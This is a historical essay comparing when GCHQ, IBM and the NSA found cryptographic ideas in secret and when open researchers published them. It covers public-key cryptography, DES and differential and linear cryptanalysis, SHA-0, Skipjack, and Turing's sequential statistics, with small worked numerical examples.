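Unlike the NSA's early computers, which needed factories and large budgets, public-key cryptography needed only an idea and some number theory, so outsiders had a fair chance of finding it without government help. Three people at GCHQ worked it out between 1969 and 1976, and American academics published much the same methods in 1976 and 1977. Dated papers from both groups show the lag between them for each idea.

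### The key-distribution problem

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to agree on a key. An eavesdropper could copy a key sent over the line they were trying to protect, so somebody had to carry it. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending vetted riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, and American officials shipping tons of keys around the world on cards, paper tape and floppy disks. A dishonest courier could sell the keys. The number of keys also grows much faster than the number of users. If every pair of users needs its own key, 100 users need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 keys, and 1,000 users need 499,500.

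By the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to manage their encryption keys. James Ellis, who worked in the part of GCHQ that designed ciphers for the government, took up the problem. Like everyone else, he thought it obvious that sender and recipient had to share some secret in advance.

### Ellis's proof

Ellis changed his mind when he came across a Bell Telephone Laboratories report from October 1944. Its unknown author had proposed protecting speech on a telephone call by having the listener add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear mostly noise, but the listener knew exactly what the noise was and could subtract it. The speaker did not need to know any secret. Ellis concluded that people could communicate securely without a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption.

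He then wondered whether ordinary encrypted messages could work the same way. The question came to him in bed one night, and he had a proof within a few minutes. Ellis, in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, a secret report of January 1970, imagined three enormous tables of numbers. Everyone could have copies, including the eavesdropper. The recipient and sender use them like this:

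1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table, and sends the result, x. In modern terms, k is the private key and x is the public key.
2. The sender looks up the message p in column x of the second table and sends the number found there, z.
3. The recipient looks up z and k together in the third table and finds p.

The third table gives the right answer because its maker has worked through every combination of k and p in advance and recorded the result. The first two tables list their numbers in random order, so an eavesdropper who has seen x and z can find k or p only by searching. If the numbers are 100 bits long, the search covers about 10³⁰ entries.

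Nobody could build tables that large, and Ellis used them only to show that such a system was logically possible. To make it practical, somebody had to find a formula to replace the tables. Ellis wrote that his own attempts to find one had sometimes seemed "tantalisingly near to success".

According to Cocks (2008), *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle to public-key cryptography but could not see how to do it. Several studies by mathematicians and engineers between 1970 and 1973 produced no useful result.

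### Cocks's method

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he had been there less than six weeks when a colleague, Nick Patterson, described Ellis's problem to him in mathematical terms. Cocks worked out a solution at home that evening. He thinks it helped that he did not know how many people had already failed.

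Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, relied on the fact that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but hard to recover them from the product. The method is easiest to follow with very small primes. The recipient chooses p = 5 and q = 7, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, n = 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35, and keeps only the remainder:

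2³⁵ mod 35 = 18

The sender transmits 18. The recipient raises that to the 11th power and again keeps the remainder:

18¹¹ mod 35 = 2

The recipient must know that 35 is 5 × 7 to find the 11. When successive powers of 2 are divided by 5, the remainders are 2, 4, 3, 1, and then 2 again, repeating every 4 steps. The same is true for any other number not divisible by 5, though some patterns are shorter. With 7, the remainders repeat every 6 steps. Both patterns repeat every 12 steps, since 12 is the smallest number divisible by both 4 and 6. Raising a number to a power one more than a multiple of 12 therefore gives the original number back, mod 35. The sender raised the message to the power 35, and the recipient raises the result to the power 11, which makes the total power 35 × 11 = 385. Since 385 = 32 × 12 + 1, the recipient gets the original message back.

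An eavesdropper who knows 35 and 18 has to factor 35 to get 12, and needs 12 to find the decryption exponent, 11. Factoring 35 is easy, but Cocks estimated that factoring a number n of realistic size would take about n^(1/4) steps, or 10²⁵ for a number of 100 digits. Later methods are much faster, so users now need longer numbers. In this small example, an eavesdropper could also decrypt the message by encrypting 18 again, because 18³⁵ mod 35 is 2, the original message. This almost never happens with large primes.

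In Cocks's own method, the recipient works with the two primes separately, which is quicker. In the example, 18⁵ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that meets both conditions is 2.

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published a more general version in 1977, and people call it RSA after their initials. In Cocks's method the public power is always n itself. In RSA the recipient can choose a public power e, as long as there is a private power d for which

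d × e = 1 mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

With the primes 5 and 7, for example, e could be 5, and the sender would calculate 2⁵ instead of 2³⁵. With large primes, a small e saves the sender a great deal of work. Ellis thought the differences were superficial, since Cocks's method is RSA with e = n.

### Williamson's two methods

Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, soon found another approach. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described a method that resembles sending a box back and forth with two padlocks. The sender locks the box, and the recipient adds a second lock and sends it back. The sender then takes off the first lock and returns the box to the recipient, who removes the second. In place of locks, Williamson's method raised the message to powers, which can be applied and undone in any order. Its disadvantage was that the two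 sides had to transmit three bits for every bit of the message.

His second method was simpler. It does not carry a message, but it gives both sides a number that they can use as the key for an ordinary cipher. Suppose that everybody knows the numbers 3 and 17. One side secretly picks 6, the other secretly picks 7, and they exchange

3⁶ mod 17 = 15 and 3⁷ mod 17 = 11

Each then raises the number it has received to its own secret power:

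11⁶ mod 17 = 8 and 15⁷ mod 17 = 8

Both now have the key, 8, though neither has sent it. An eavesdropper who has seen 15 and 11 would have to work out which power of 3 gives one of them. This is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to solve it when the numbers are large and well chosen.

Cocks dates the second method to the autumn of 1974. Williamson did not write it up until August 1976.

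### The open discovery

The American inventors had no access to any of this. Peter Wayner interviewed them for two *New York Times* articles in 1997, which UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000) reproduces. Whitfield Diffie became interested in 1965, when somebody told him, wrongly, that the NSA encrypted telephone calls inside its own building. Such systems usually had a central office issue a key for each call, but Diffie thought the point of cryptography was not having to trust anyone except the person at the other end.

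Whitfield Diffie found very little to read about cryptography. Many of Martin Hellman's colleagues at Stanford thought the subject was "born classified", like the secrets of the atomic bomb. Diffie travelled around the country looking for people who would talk about it, and in September 1974 he made a half-hour appointment with Hellman. They talked until nearly midnight and then began to work together.

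Ralph Merkle, who joined Diffie and Hellman as a graduate student, was also looking for a way to communicate securely with a stranger. Diffie heard about this from a Berkeley student, Peter Blattman, and persuaded Blattman that it was impossible, but then went back to thinking about the problem himself. Diffie says he would probably never have made his discovery without that conversation.

Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976, without a working method. Ellis read the paper and commented, "They are where I started in 1969." That November, Diffie and Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography", which contained the key exchange that Williamson had already found. Hellman credited another mathematician, John Gill, with suggesting that he look at powers.

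Rivest, Shamir and Adleman produced a full public-key cipher in April 1977. *Scientific American* described it in August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Cocks learned of the cipher when he happened to read the magazine over lunch.

| Idea | Secret date | Open date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years 5 months |
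| Cipher based on factoring | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (RSA) | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Autumn 1974 (Williamson; written up August 1976) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 2 years, or 3 months from the written version |
| Digital signatures | No known secret discovery | 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | None: outsiders were first |

The lags are all much shorter than the 27 years between Ellis's report and GCHQ's official disclosure in 1997. For about 21 of those years, the rest of the world had the idea but did not know that GCHQ had found it first.

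GCHQ's lead also shrank quickly. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's cipher, while open researchers took ten months to get from the June 1976 paper to RSA. This is only one comparison, and luck played a large part, since Cocks needed just an evening once somebody had asked him. But publication is a good way to get a problem to the right person, and GCHQ could ask only its own staff and cleared allies.

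### Digital signatures

Diffie and Hellman also saw that a public-key system could show who had sent a message. In RSA, for example, the owner of a private key can use it to sign a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key could have made it.

There is no evidence that GCHQ found this first. Its staff worried about authentication, because an enemy could pretend to be the recipient and send out a false public key. Cocks says that Ellis learned how to solve the problem from Diffie and Hellman's first paper. GCHQ had had the necessary mathematics since 1973, because Cocks's two steps also work in the opposite order, but apparently nobody there had thought of using them that way.

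Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British missed digital signatures because they worked for the military. Soldiers take orders through a fixed chain of command and seldom need to deal securely with strangers, whereas businesses do so all the time. This is plausible, but Schneier is wrong that the British did not see their invention as a way to manage keys. Managing keys was the reason for the research, and in his 1970 report Ellis named setting keys remotely as a "very profitable use".

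### Why GCHQ did little with the idea

GCHQ shared the idea with allied agencies and studied how to build it. The engineers preferred Williamson's approach to Cocks's. But cost was a serious obstacle, because the system was meant to save money on distributing keys. Cocks says the system would have needed special hardware and still been very slow, and he thinks GCHQ was right to reject it at the time.

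Judging by Williamson's figures, this seems to have been a closer decision than Cocks implies. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. That is far too slow for encrypting a conversation, but it might have been acceptable for replacing a courier. He thought GCHQ could build the system with the technology of the time, and that special hardware would easily reach the speed of a telegraph.

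Williamson was more worried about security. He had come "to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he could not prove that his method was hard to break. He knew nobody could prove this for ordinary ciphers either, but it still bothered him. He wrote that he lacked the background to follow a relevant paper in the open literature, and left one question for "someone who knows more number theory than myself". He could ask only people with clearance, whereas an academic, as Campbell (1999) points out in *Going to war over prime numbers*, could have asked the best people anywhere in the world.

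Outside scrutiny was useful. By 1982 Shamir had shown how to break Merkle and Hellman's knapsack system. RSA and the key exchange survived similar scrutiny, which gave people a reason to trust them, though it didn't prove them secure. GCHQ could get this reassurance only after outsiders had published the methods.

GCHQ also saw little market for public-key cryptography. Few people outside government used cryptography professionally, and Cocks did not foresee the internet. Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, was puzzled by the academics' interest in the field. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the only early buyers of encryption apart from governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the researchers what they were doing, and they explained that businesses would need to protect their computers.

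Ellis seems to have agreed that the outsiders saw more in the idea. Diffie went to meet him in 1982, and Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) quotes Ellis as saying "you people made much more of it than we did." Diffie gave Wayner a slightly different wording and said Ellis made the remark within an hour of their meeting.

Ellis's account of the 1982 visit does not include the remark. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre, summarises a classified memo that Ellis wrote that September. According to the memo, Diffie suddenly asked Ellis how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, and Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Ellis wrote that he had given away practically nothing. He was unlikely to tell his employers about an indiscretion, so the memo is not strong evidence against Diffie's version, and the remark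 itself is a fair description of what happened.

### Did GCHQ really get there first?

GCHQ had nearly told the story in 1987. Singh says officials became more cautious after Peter Wright, a retired British intelligence officer, published embarrassing memoirs that year. In a notice issued ten years later, GCHQ said only that there had been "no urgency"; Gutmann (1997) copied the notice to a mailing list in *UK spooks invent RSA*. In December 1997 Cocks was due to present new public-key research at a conference in Cirencester, and he expected people to ask about his earlier work. GCHQ published Ellis's history two days before the talk, after Ellis had died on 25 November.

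The first documents that GCHQ put online were retyped copies. Campbell reported in 1999 that GCHQ would not supply the originals, and Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Historians could not check whether somebody had improved the text or changed the dates. According to a contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange, the security researcher Ross Anderson suggested that officials might have altered the documents to conceal GCHQ's part in the work.

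The same contributor noticed that Williamson's 1974 paper describes Cocks's method as transmitting two bits for every bit of message, although in Cocks's note the encrypted message is no longer than the original. Williamson was probably also counting the public number n, which the recipient has to send first and which is about as long as one block of the message.

The best independent evidence of the British precedent is an internal memo that Andrew Arenth, an NSA official, wrote on 15 October 1976 to assess the damage from Diffie and Hellman's work. According to Bomgardner, Arenth described a top-secret 1974 paper by Williamson that used the discrete logarithm problem. The memo predates RSA and the publication of "New Directions", and the NSA had no obvious reason to invent a British precedent in its own secret files.

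*NSA Releases UK Crypto Docs*, a notice that Hodges (2007) forwarded to a mailing list in March 2007, announced that the NSA had released nine papers under the Freedom of Information Act. In one, written in December 1977, Ellis said that non-secret encryption had reached the stage where people were considering applications. That paper was written too late to prove that GCHQ preceded RSA, but it fits the official chronology. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reported that GCHQ released scans of two of Ellis's 1970 reports in 2016 to accompany a speech by its director at MIT. The Stack Exchange contributor compared scans of Ellis's report and Cocks's note with the retyped versions and found only minor differences, such as formatting and typing errors.

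Ellis's priority is well established, because Williamson's January 1974 paper responded to the problem Ellis had posed. Cocks's claim to have preceded RSA depends more on GCHQ's own papers, but the scan supports it and Williamson's January paper cites his note. The date of Williamson's key exchange is the least certain. He wrote it up at about the same time as Diffie and Hellman wrote up theirs, and the autumn 1974 date seems to come from people's memories. That date is still believable, since the method is a short step from his January paper. Diffie accepts the British claim in substance.

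### Did the NSA have it in the 1960s?

The evidence for an even earlier American discovery is much weaker. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher, reviews it on a Columbia University web page. Inman claimed, without giving evidence, that the NSA had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, which would put the discovery in the mid-1960s. Campbell's version of the claim dates it to the early 1970s.

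Jim Frazer, a recently retired senior NSA official, gave a more specific account at a conference in 1993. He said that the invention grew out of a memo that President Kennedy signed in June 1962 about locks to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bellovin's colleague Matt Blaze obtained a redacted copy of the memo. Nothing in the released text requires public-key cryptography, and ordinary cryptography is enough to arm a weapon. Bellovin suspects that the officials also wanted proof of who had given the order, for which a digital signature would be ideal. The released text doesn't confirm his guess.

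Bellovin also points to the STU-III, a secure American government telephone that used public keys. He had heard that the project began in the mid-1970s, and he doubts that the NSA would have trusted new mathematics for top-secret calls without studying it for years. But the earliest published starting date he could find was 1983, and even a project that began in the mid-1970s could have used the British work.

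Arenth's 1976 memo counts against the claim. In Bomgardner's summary, Arenth credits the logarithm method to Williamson and mentions no earlier American discovery, an odd omission if the NSA had known about the idea for a decade. A separate group in the agency may have kept its work from him. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, told Wayner that an NSA employee had spoken of "the guys who did this", who did not want to be interviewed. Unless the agency releases a dated document showing earlier work, the most likely explanation is that it learned of public-key cryptography from GCHQ.

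### What secrecy delayed, and for whom

If GCHQ had published each result when it was written down, researchers working in the open could have had the general idea six years sooner and a working cipher three years sooner. An obligation to publish would hardly have stopped GCHQ from paying for the research, since one key step took a few minutes and another took an evening.

Ellis's proof might have been the most useful thing to publish, even though nobody could use it directly. Diffie had told Blattman that the problem was impossible, and a published proof would have shown that it was worth working on. The wider secrecy around cryptography probably held the field back too, by discouraging people from entering it and leaving those who did with little to read.

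Secrecy at GCHQ probably delayed products by less time than it delayed the theory, and a year or two seems a reasonable guess. Cocks dates the first experimental hardware to about 1980 and commercial products to about 1985. Having the theory three years earlier would have helped, but manufacturers would still have had to wait for faster chips. Inman recalled that demand grew more slowly than he had feared, even when good systems were available. The secrecy probably did not delay online shopping at all, because there was no mass internet until the 1990s.

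Secrecy also kept the idea from people in the American government who could have used it. Gus Simmons, an American specialist in the control of nuclear weapons, said he first learned of public-key cryptography from *Scientific American*. He was flying to Australia to give a talk, and he tore up the talk and wrote a new one on the plane. The NSA had known about the British work since 1976 at the latest. Campbell reports that by 1986 RSA was in American monitoring equipment around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Without the secrecy, that equipment could perhaps have been ready a year or two earlier. Campbell also quotes Bruce Schneier asking whether British secrecy might have delayed the end of the Cold War, but that puts too much weight on one component of arms control.

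Secrecy may have had a longer-lasting effect through patents. Because GCHQ had published nothing, the Americans could patent the key exchange and RSA. The key-exchange patent lasted until September 1997 and the RSA patent until September 2000, and programmers complained that the licences made it harder to add encryption to software. If GCHQ had published in 1973 and 1974, the Americans would have had trouble getting such broad patents. Williamson told Wayner that mathematical equations were not patentable in Britain then, so anyone could have used the methods for free. Hellman also blamed export restrictions and slow standard-setting, and it is hard to say how much difference the patents made.

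The British inventors waited longest for credit. Williamson said he had felt bad when others found the solution, but accepted this as part of working for the government. Hellman sympathised. He compared such discoveries to gold nuggets that God had left in the forest, and asked who was to say he deserved the credit if he stubbed his toe on one.

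## How long did secret codebreaking methods stay ahead of open research?

GCHQ led outsiders in public-key cryptography by at most about six years. At least one codebreaking method, differential cryptanalysis, stayed secret much longer. IBM had found it by 1974, and outsiders published it in 1990. The method works against many ciphers, but its history mostly concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and which became the most widely used cipher of its kind.

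### How differential cryptanalysis works

DES mixes a message with the key and then replaces small groups of bits using fixed lookup tables called S-boxes. It does this in 16 rounds. The other steps only add or rearrange bits, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on the S-boxes. Each one takes in six bits and gives out four. The first row of one real S-box makes a smaller table that is enough to show the method:

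| Input | Output | Input | Output | Input | Output | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 7 |

Suppose a toy cipher adds a secret key to the message, looks up the result in this table, and adds a second secret key to the output. It adds bit by bit, as the Tunny machine did. An attacker who sees one encrypted message cannot tell what went into the table. But if two messages differ by 11 (1011 in binary), the first key changes both in the same way, and the inputs to the table still differ by 11. The second key likewise has no effect on the difference between the outputs. Eight pairs of inputs differ by 11:

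| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 11 | 14 and 12 | 2 |
| 1 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 2 |
| 2 and 9 | 13 and 10 | 7 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 and 15 | 2 and 7 | 5 |
| 5 and 14 | 15 and 0 | 15 |
| 6 and 13 | 11 and 9 | 2 |
| 7 and 12 | 8 and 5 | 13 |

Half the pairs give a difference of 2, although there are 15 possible differences. The attacker can use this unevenness to find the key. For example, if messages 6 and 13 produce encrypted messages that differ by 7, the inputs to the table must have been 2 and 9. The first key is then either 6 + 2 = 4 or 6 + 9 = 15 (adding bit by bit), and the attacker can find out which by using a pair with another starting difference.

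In a cipher with many rounds, the attacker can predict a likely chain of differences but cannot see the ones in the middle. The attacker encrypts many pairs, tries possible keys for the last round, and undoes that round with each key. The right key produces the predicted difference more often than the wrong ones. The less likely the chain is, the more pairs the attacker needs.

One of the designers of DES, Don Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, worked through the best chain for the attacker. It disturbs three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. The chance that all three behave as predicted is

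7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

The attacker can bypass some of the first and last rounds, so the chain has to hold for only twelve rounds. Only six of those disturb any S-boxes, so the chain holds for about one in 234⁶, or 2⁴⁷, pairs.

The differential attack on full DES needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, more than a million gigabytes, and the attacker must somehow get the target's own machine to encrypt them. Trying every key takes up to 2⁵⁶ steps, about 500 times as many, but attackers can do that on their own machines. Coppersmith therefore considered the differential attack infeasible. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, pointed out that it works even if the target keeps changing keys. A thief attacking a bank would need only one key that was still valid to forge a large transfer.

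### Sixteen years of silence

IBM began developing the cipher in the early 1970s, when a bank asked it to protect the messages that tell cash machines to pay out. The NSA gave technical advice. The government published the cipher in full, but not the reasons for the design of the S-boxes.

According to Coppersmith, the IBM team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974, called it the "T attack", and designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the method secret because it was useful against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American lead in cryptography. Another designer, Walter Tuchman, said the team numbered its documents and locked them in safes (quoted by Steven Levy, cited in the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*).

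Outsiders approached the idea from several directions at about the same time. In 1988 Bert den Boer used differences to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and papers by Eli Biham and Shamir soon followed. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, presented in 1992, extended the attack to all 16 rounds. This fits Merton's view that discoveries become likely once enough people work on a problem, and his warning that they may take a long time when few do.

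Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Coppersmith told them that his team had known the method all along. He published the design rules in 1994. One required that changing a single input bit of an S-box change at least two output bits, so that small differences would quickly spread to other S-boxes. Another required that, among all input pairs with a given difference, at most a quarter produce the same output difference. The toy table would fail that rule. A further rule was meant to make the three-box chain as unlikely as the designers could make it.

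Biham and Shamir's experiments support Coppersmith's account. They found that DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break. Reordering the original eight S-boxes in one particular way cut the number of chosen messages needed for an attack from 2⁴⁷ to 2³⁸. Even changing one entry in one S-box could weaken the cipher.

But outsiders could not tell this in the 1970s. Hellman, Diffie, Merkle and four colleagues found some of the rules in 1976 by studying the tables. The rules showed that the tables were not random, but deliberate weaknesses would also have left patterns. Many people suspected a trapdoor, as they later did with the elliptic-curve seeds. *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Bruce Schneier as saying that academics took two decades to work out that the NSA's "tweaks" had improved the cipher. Coppersmith credits IBM with the design, so it is unclear how much the NSA contributed beyond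 advice and a request for silence.

Secrecy did little for users of DES, which already resisted the attack, and it hurt people who used other ciphers. Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version of FEAL with about 128 chosen messages. They broke the 16-round version of Khafre, a cipher by Merkle, in about an hour on a personal computer. They broke GDES, a supposedly faster and equally secure variant of DES, with six messages in less than 0.2 seconds. If IBM had published the method in 1977, the designers of these ciphers could have tested them against it. Foreign governments could have tested their own ciphers too, which American officials wanted to avoid.

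### The 56-bit key

The critics had a better case about the length of the key. DES was an improved version of an IBM cipher, Lucifer, which had a 128-bit key in one of its versions. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each trying one key every microsecond, could search every key in about a day, at a cost of about $5,000 per key found. A government could afford that, so critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break.

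A longer key would have protected DES against differential cryptanalysis less than its length suggests. Biham and Shamir found that 2⁶¹ steps were enough to break a version with an independent key for each round, 768 bits in total. This version would still have defeated Diffie and Hellman's machine, and very few attackers could have obtained 2⁶¹ messages from a target. The NSA could have known about the differential attack and still preferred a short key. Worried users could encrypt each message three times with two keys, which raised the number of possible key pairs to about 5 × 10³³.

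### What the designers of DES missed

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi presented a better attack, linear cryptanalysis. As in Tutte's wartime attack on Tunny, the attacker looks for sums of bits that agree slightly more or slightly less than half the time. In the toy table, for example, the sum of the second and third input bits equals the sum of the first, third and fourth output bits for 12 of the 16 inputs. Linking such relations through all the rounds gives the attacker a very weak statistical clue about the key, which becomes reliable with enough messages.

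*Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994) describes an attack on DES that needed 2⁴⁷ messages. The attacker had to know what the messages said but did not have to choose them. *Linear Cryptanalysis of DES* (Schneier, 1994), sent to a mailing list a few days after the announcement, reports that by January 1994 Matsui needed only 2⁴³ messages and 50 days on 12 workstations.

The IBM team had only partly guarded against this. One of its rules was that no single output bit of an S-box should be too close to a sum of input bits. The relation in the toy table combines three output bits, and Coppersmith could not recall any rule about combinations of output bits. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the order of the S-boxes is among the 9 to 16 per cent of orders that protect least against linear cryptanalysis. The designers had chosen their S-boxes very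 carefully to resist differential attacks, so they probably did not know about the linear one. The NSA might have known about it and said nothing, but there is no evidence that it did.

### A correction without a reason

In 1993 NIST issued a standard called the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA). A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint, which for SHA is 160 bits long. People usually sign the fingerprint instead of the whole message, so a forger who finds two messages with the same fingerprint can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. With a sound 160-bit function, finding such a pair takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

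Two years later the government made a small change to SHA, citing an unspecified technical weakness. The NSA had reportedly found an attack. In 1998, *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, by Chabaud and Joux, described an attack on the original version that needed about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than an attack should have needed. Xiaoyun Wang had independently found a similar attack in 1997.

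SHA's weakness was in how it expanded each block of sixteen 32-bit words into 80 words. It made each new word by combining four earlier ones bit by bit, so each bit depended only on bits in the same position in earlier words. Chabaud and Joux could therefore study one position at a time, with only 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible inputs. They found 128 patterns of changes that might cancel out by the end. The 1995 correction rotated each new word by one bit, which mixed the positions together, and the attack on the corrected version was no faster than trying inputs at random.

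Chabaud and Joux called this strong evidence that the change had made SHA more secure. *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) describes their attack only as a partial explanation for the original's withdrawal. The NSA may have had a different or better attack. Either way, users got the correction at least two years before anyone outside the NSA published the reason for it, so this secret did help defenders. It would have helped less if many users had distrusted the unexplained change and kept the old version.

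### Skipjack in the open

The government published the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to examine a recent secret design. The NSA had developed Skipjack, which has an 80-bit key and 32 rounds, for the Clipper chip, a government plan for encryption with a built-in way for officials to recover the keys. Five outside cryptographers had reviewed the cipher in 1993, but no other outsiders could study it until it was published. According to Crypto Museum, Matt Blaze found a way to bypass the key-recovery feature in 1994, while the cipher was still secret.

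The day after the release, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) announced in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* that, after several hours' work, they could break a 16-round version faster than by trying every key. A week later, in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, they reported breaking all 32 rounds of a version that left out three of the 320 additions of data words they counted in Skipjack. The attack needed about 500 chosen messages and a few seconds on a personal computer.

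The most important result came from looking for pairs of differences that can never occur together. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005), an expanded version of a 1999 paper, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir explain how they found one. Skipjack divides a message into four words. If two messages differ only in the second word, their fourth words must be the same twelve rounds later. But working backwards from a certain later difference shows that the fourth words must differ at that same point. This contradiction means the starting and later differences can never occur together, so an attacker can reject any key that implies they did, until only one key is left.

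This attack works on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds but does not directly apply to the complete cipher. It takes 2⁷⁸ steps, compared with 2⁸⁰ for trying every key, so it is at best about four times as fast. Schneier speculated that the NSA had not known the method when it designed Skipjack, according to the encyclopedia article *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*. That is plausible, since few designers would knowingly leave a margin of one round, but the published results cannot confirm it. A designer who knew exactly how far the best attack reached might also have stopped just beyond it to keep the cipher fast.

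### Turing, Wald and the value of stopping early

Secrecy around codebreaking also hid some useful statistics. At Bletchley Park in 1940 or 1941, Turing developed a way to test a guess by adding up evidence one piece at a time and stopping as soon as the answer was clear enough. He scored each piece in units called decibans:

score = 10 × log₁₀(probability of the evidence if the guess is right ÷ probability if it is wrong)

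Suppose two encrypted messages have the same letter at one position in 17 if a codebreaker has lined them up correctly, and at one in 26 otherwise. Each match adds about 1.8 decibans to a running total, and each mismatch subtracts about 0.09. A total of 20 decibans multiplies the odds that the alignment is correct by 100. The codebreaker accepts the alignment if the total reaches an upper limit and rejects it if the total falls to a lower one. Obvious cases finish quickly, which leaves more time for difficult ones.

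Turing used this in Banburismus, a procedure for identifying one of the three wheels in the German navy's Enigma. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, explains that the navy's machine allowed 336 wheel arrangements and that a bombe took about 20 minutes to test each one. Identifying one wheel reduced the number to 42, so testing them all on a single bombe would take 14 hours instead of 112.

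Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, independently developed the same kind of test in 1943 for the American war effort, as did George Barnard in Britain. Wald's report was restricted until the government lifted the restriction, and the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* published his *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses* (1945) in June. It became the basis of a large field. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes W. Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald, calling the idea one of the "most powerful and seminal" in statistics for decades.

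Jack Good, Turing's wartime assistant, credited him in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) as one of the independent inventors. But Good wrote in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, an article for the NSA's internal journal, that Wald had taken the theory much further. Turing had noticed that one could estimate in advance how many observations a test would need, but he had not worked out the mathematics. So publishing Turing's work in 1941 would have given statisticians the idea four years earlier, but not the full theory.

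Good also published some of Turing's results without revealing their origin. One of them estimates the chance that the next observation will be of something new. If 300 of 1,000 observations are of things seen exactly once, that chance is about 300/1,000, or 30 per cent. Turing had used a more general version to study the three-letter groups that German operators chose for their messages. Good published the method in 1953 with Turing's permission, without mentioning the codebreaking or his own employer, GCHQ. Biologists and linguists could then use it without knowing that it came from work on Enigma.

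### What the lags can show

In this table, defenders are people who relied on ciphers or hash functions to protect information:

| Method | Secret date | Open date | Lag | Did secrecy help defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential testing | 1940 or 1941 | 1945 | 4–5 years | No; it helped British codebreakers |
| Turing's estimate for unseen cases | 1940 or 1941 | 1953 | 12–13 years | No; it helped British codebreakers |
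| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years | Little for DES; it left other ciphers exposed |
| Linear cryptanalysis | None known | 1993 | None known | No known secret |
| Weakness in SHA | By 1995 | 1997–98 | At least 2–3 years | Yes, because the correction came first |
| Impossible differentials (Skipjack) | None known | 1999 | None known | No clear benefit; secrecy delayed outside testing by five years |

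The lags seem to get shorter after 1974, as we would expect if more people were doing open research. Coppersmith's team had very few competitors in open research in the 1970s. When the NSA released Skipjack in 1998, two groups started on it immediately and shared their ideas.

However, the table is weak evidence for this trend. The public-key lags from the 1970s were already only two to six years, so the kind of problem may matter as much as the decade. The short lag for SHA is also partly due to the NSA, which effectively showed outsiders where to look by publishing the corrected version. And there has been less time to observe long lags for recent secrets. By 2026, the longest observable lag was 31 years for a secret from 1995, compared with 52 years for one from 1974.

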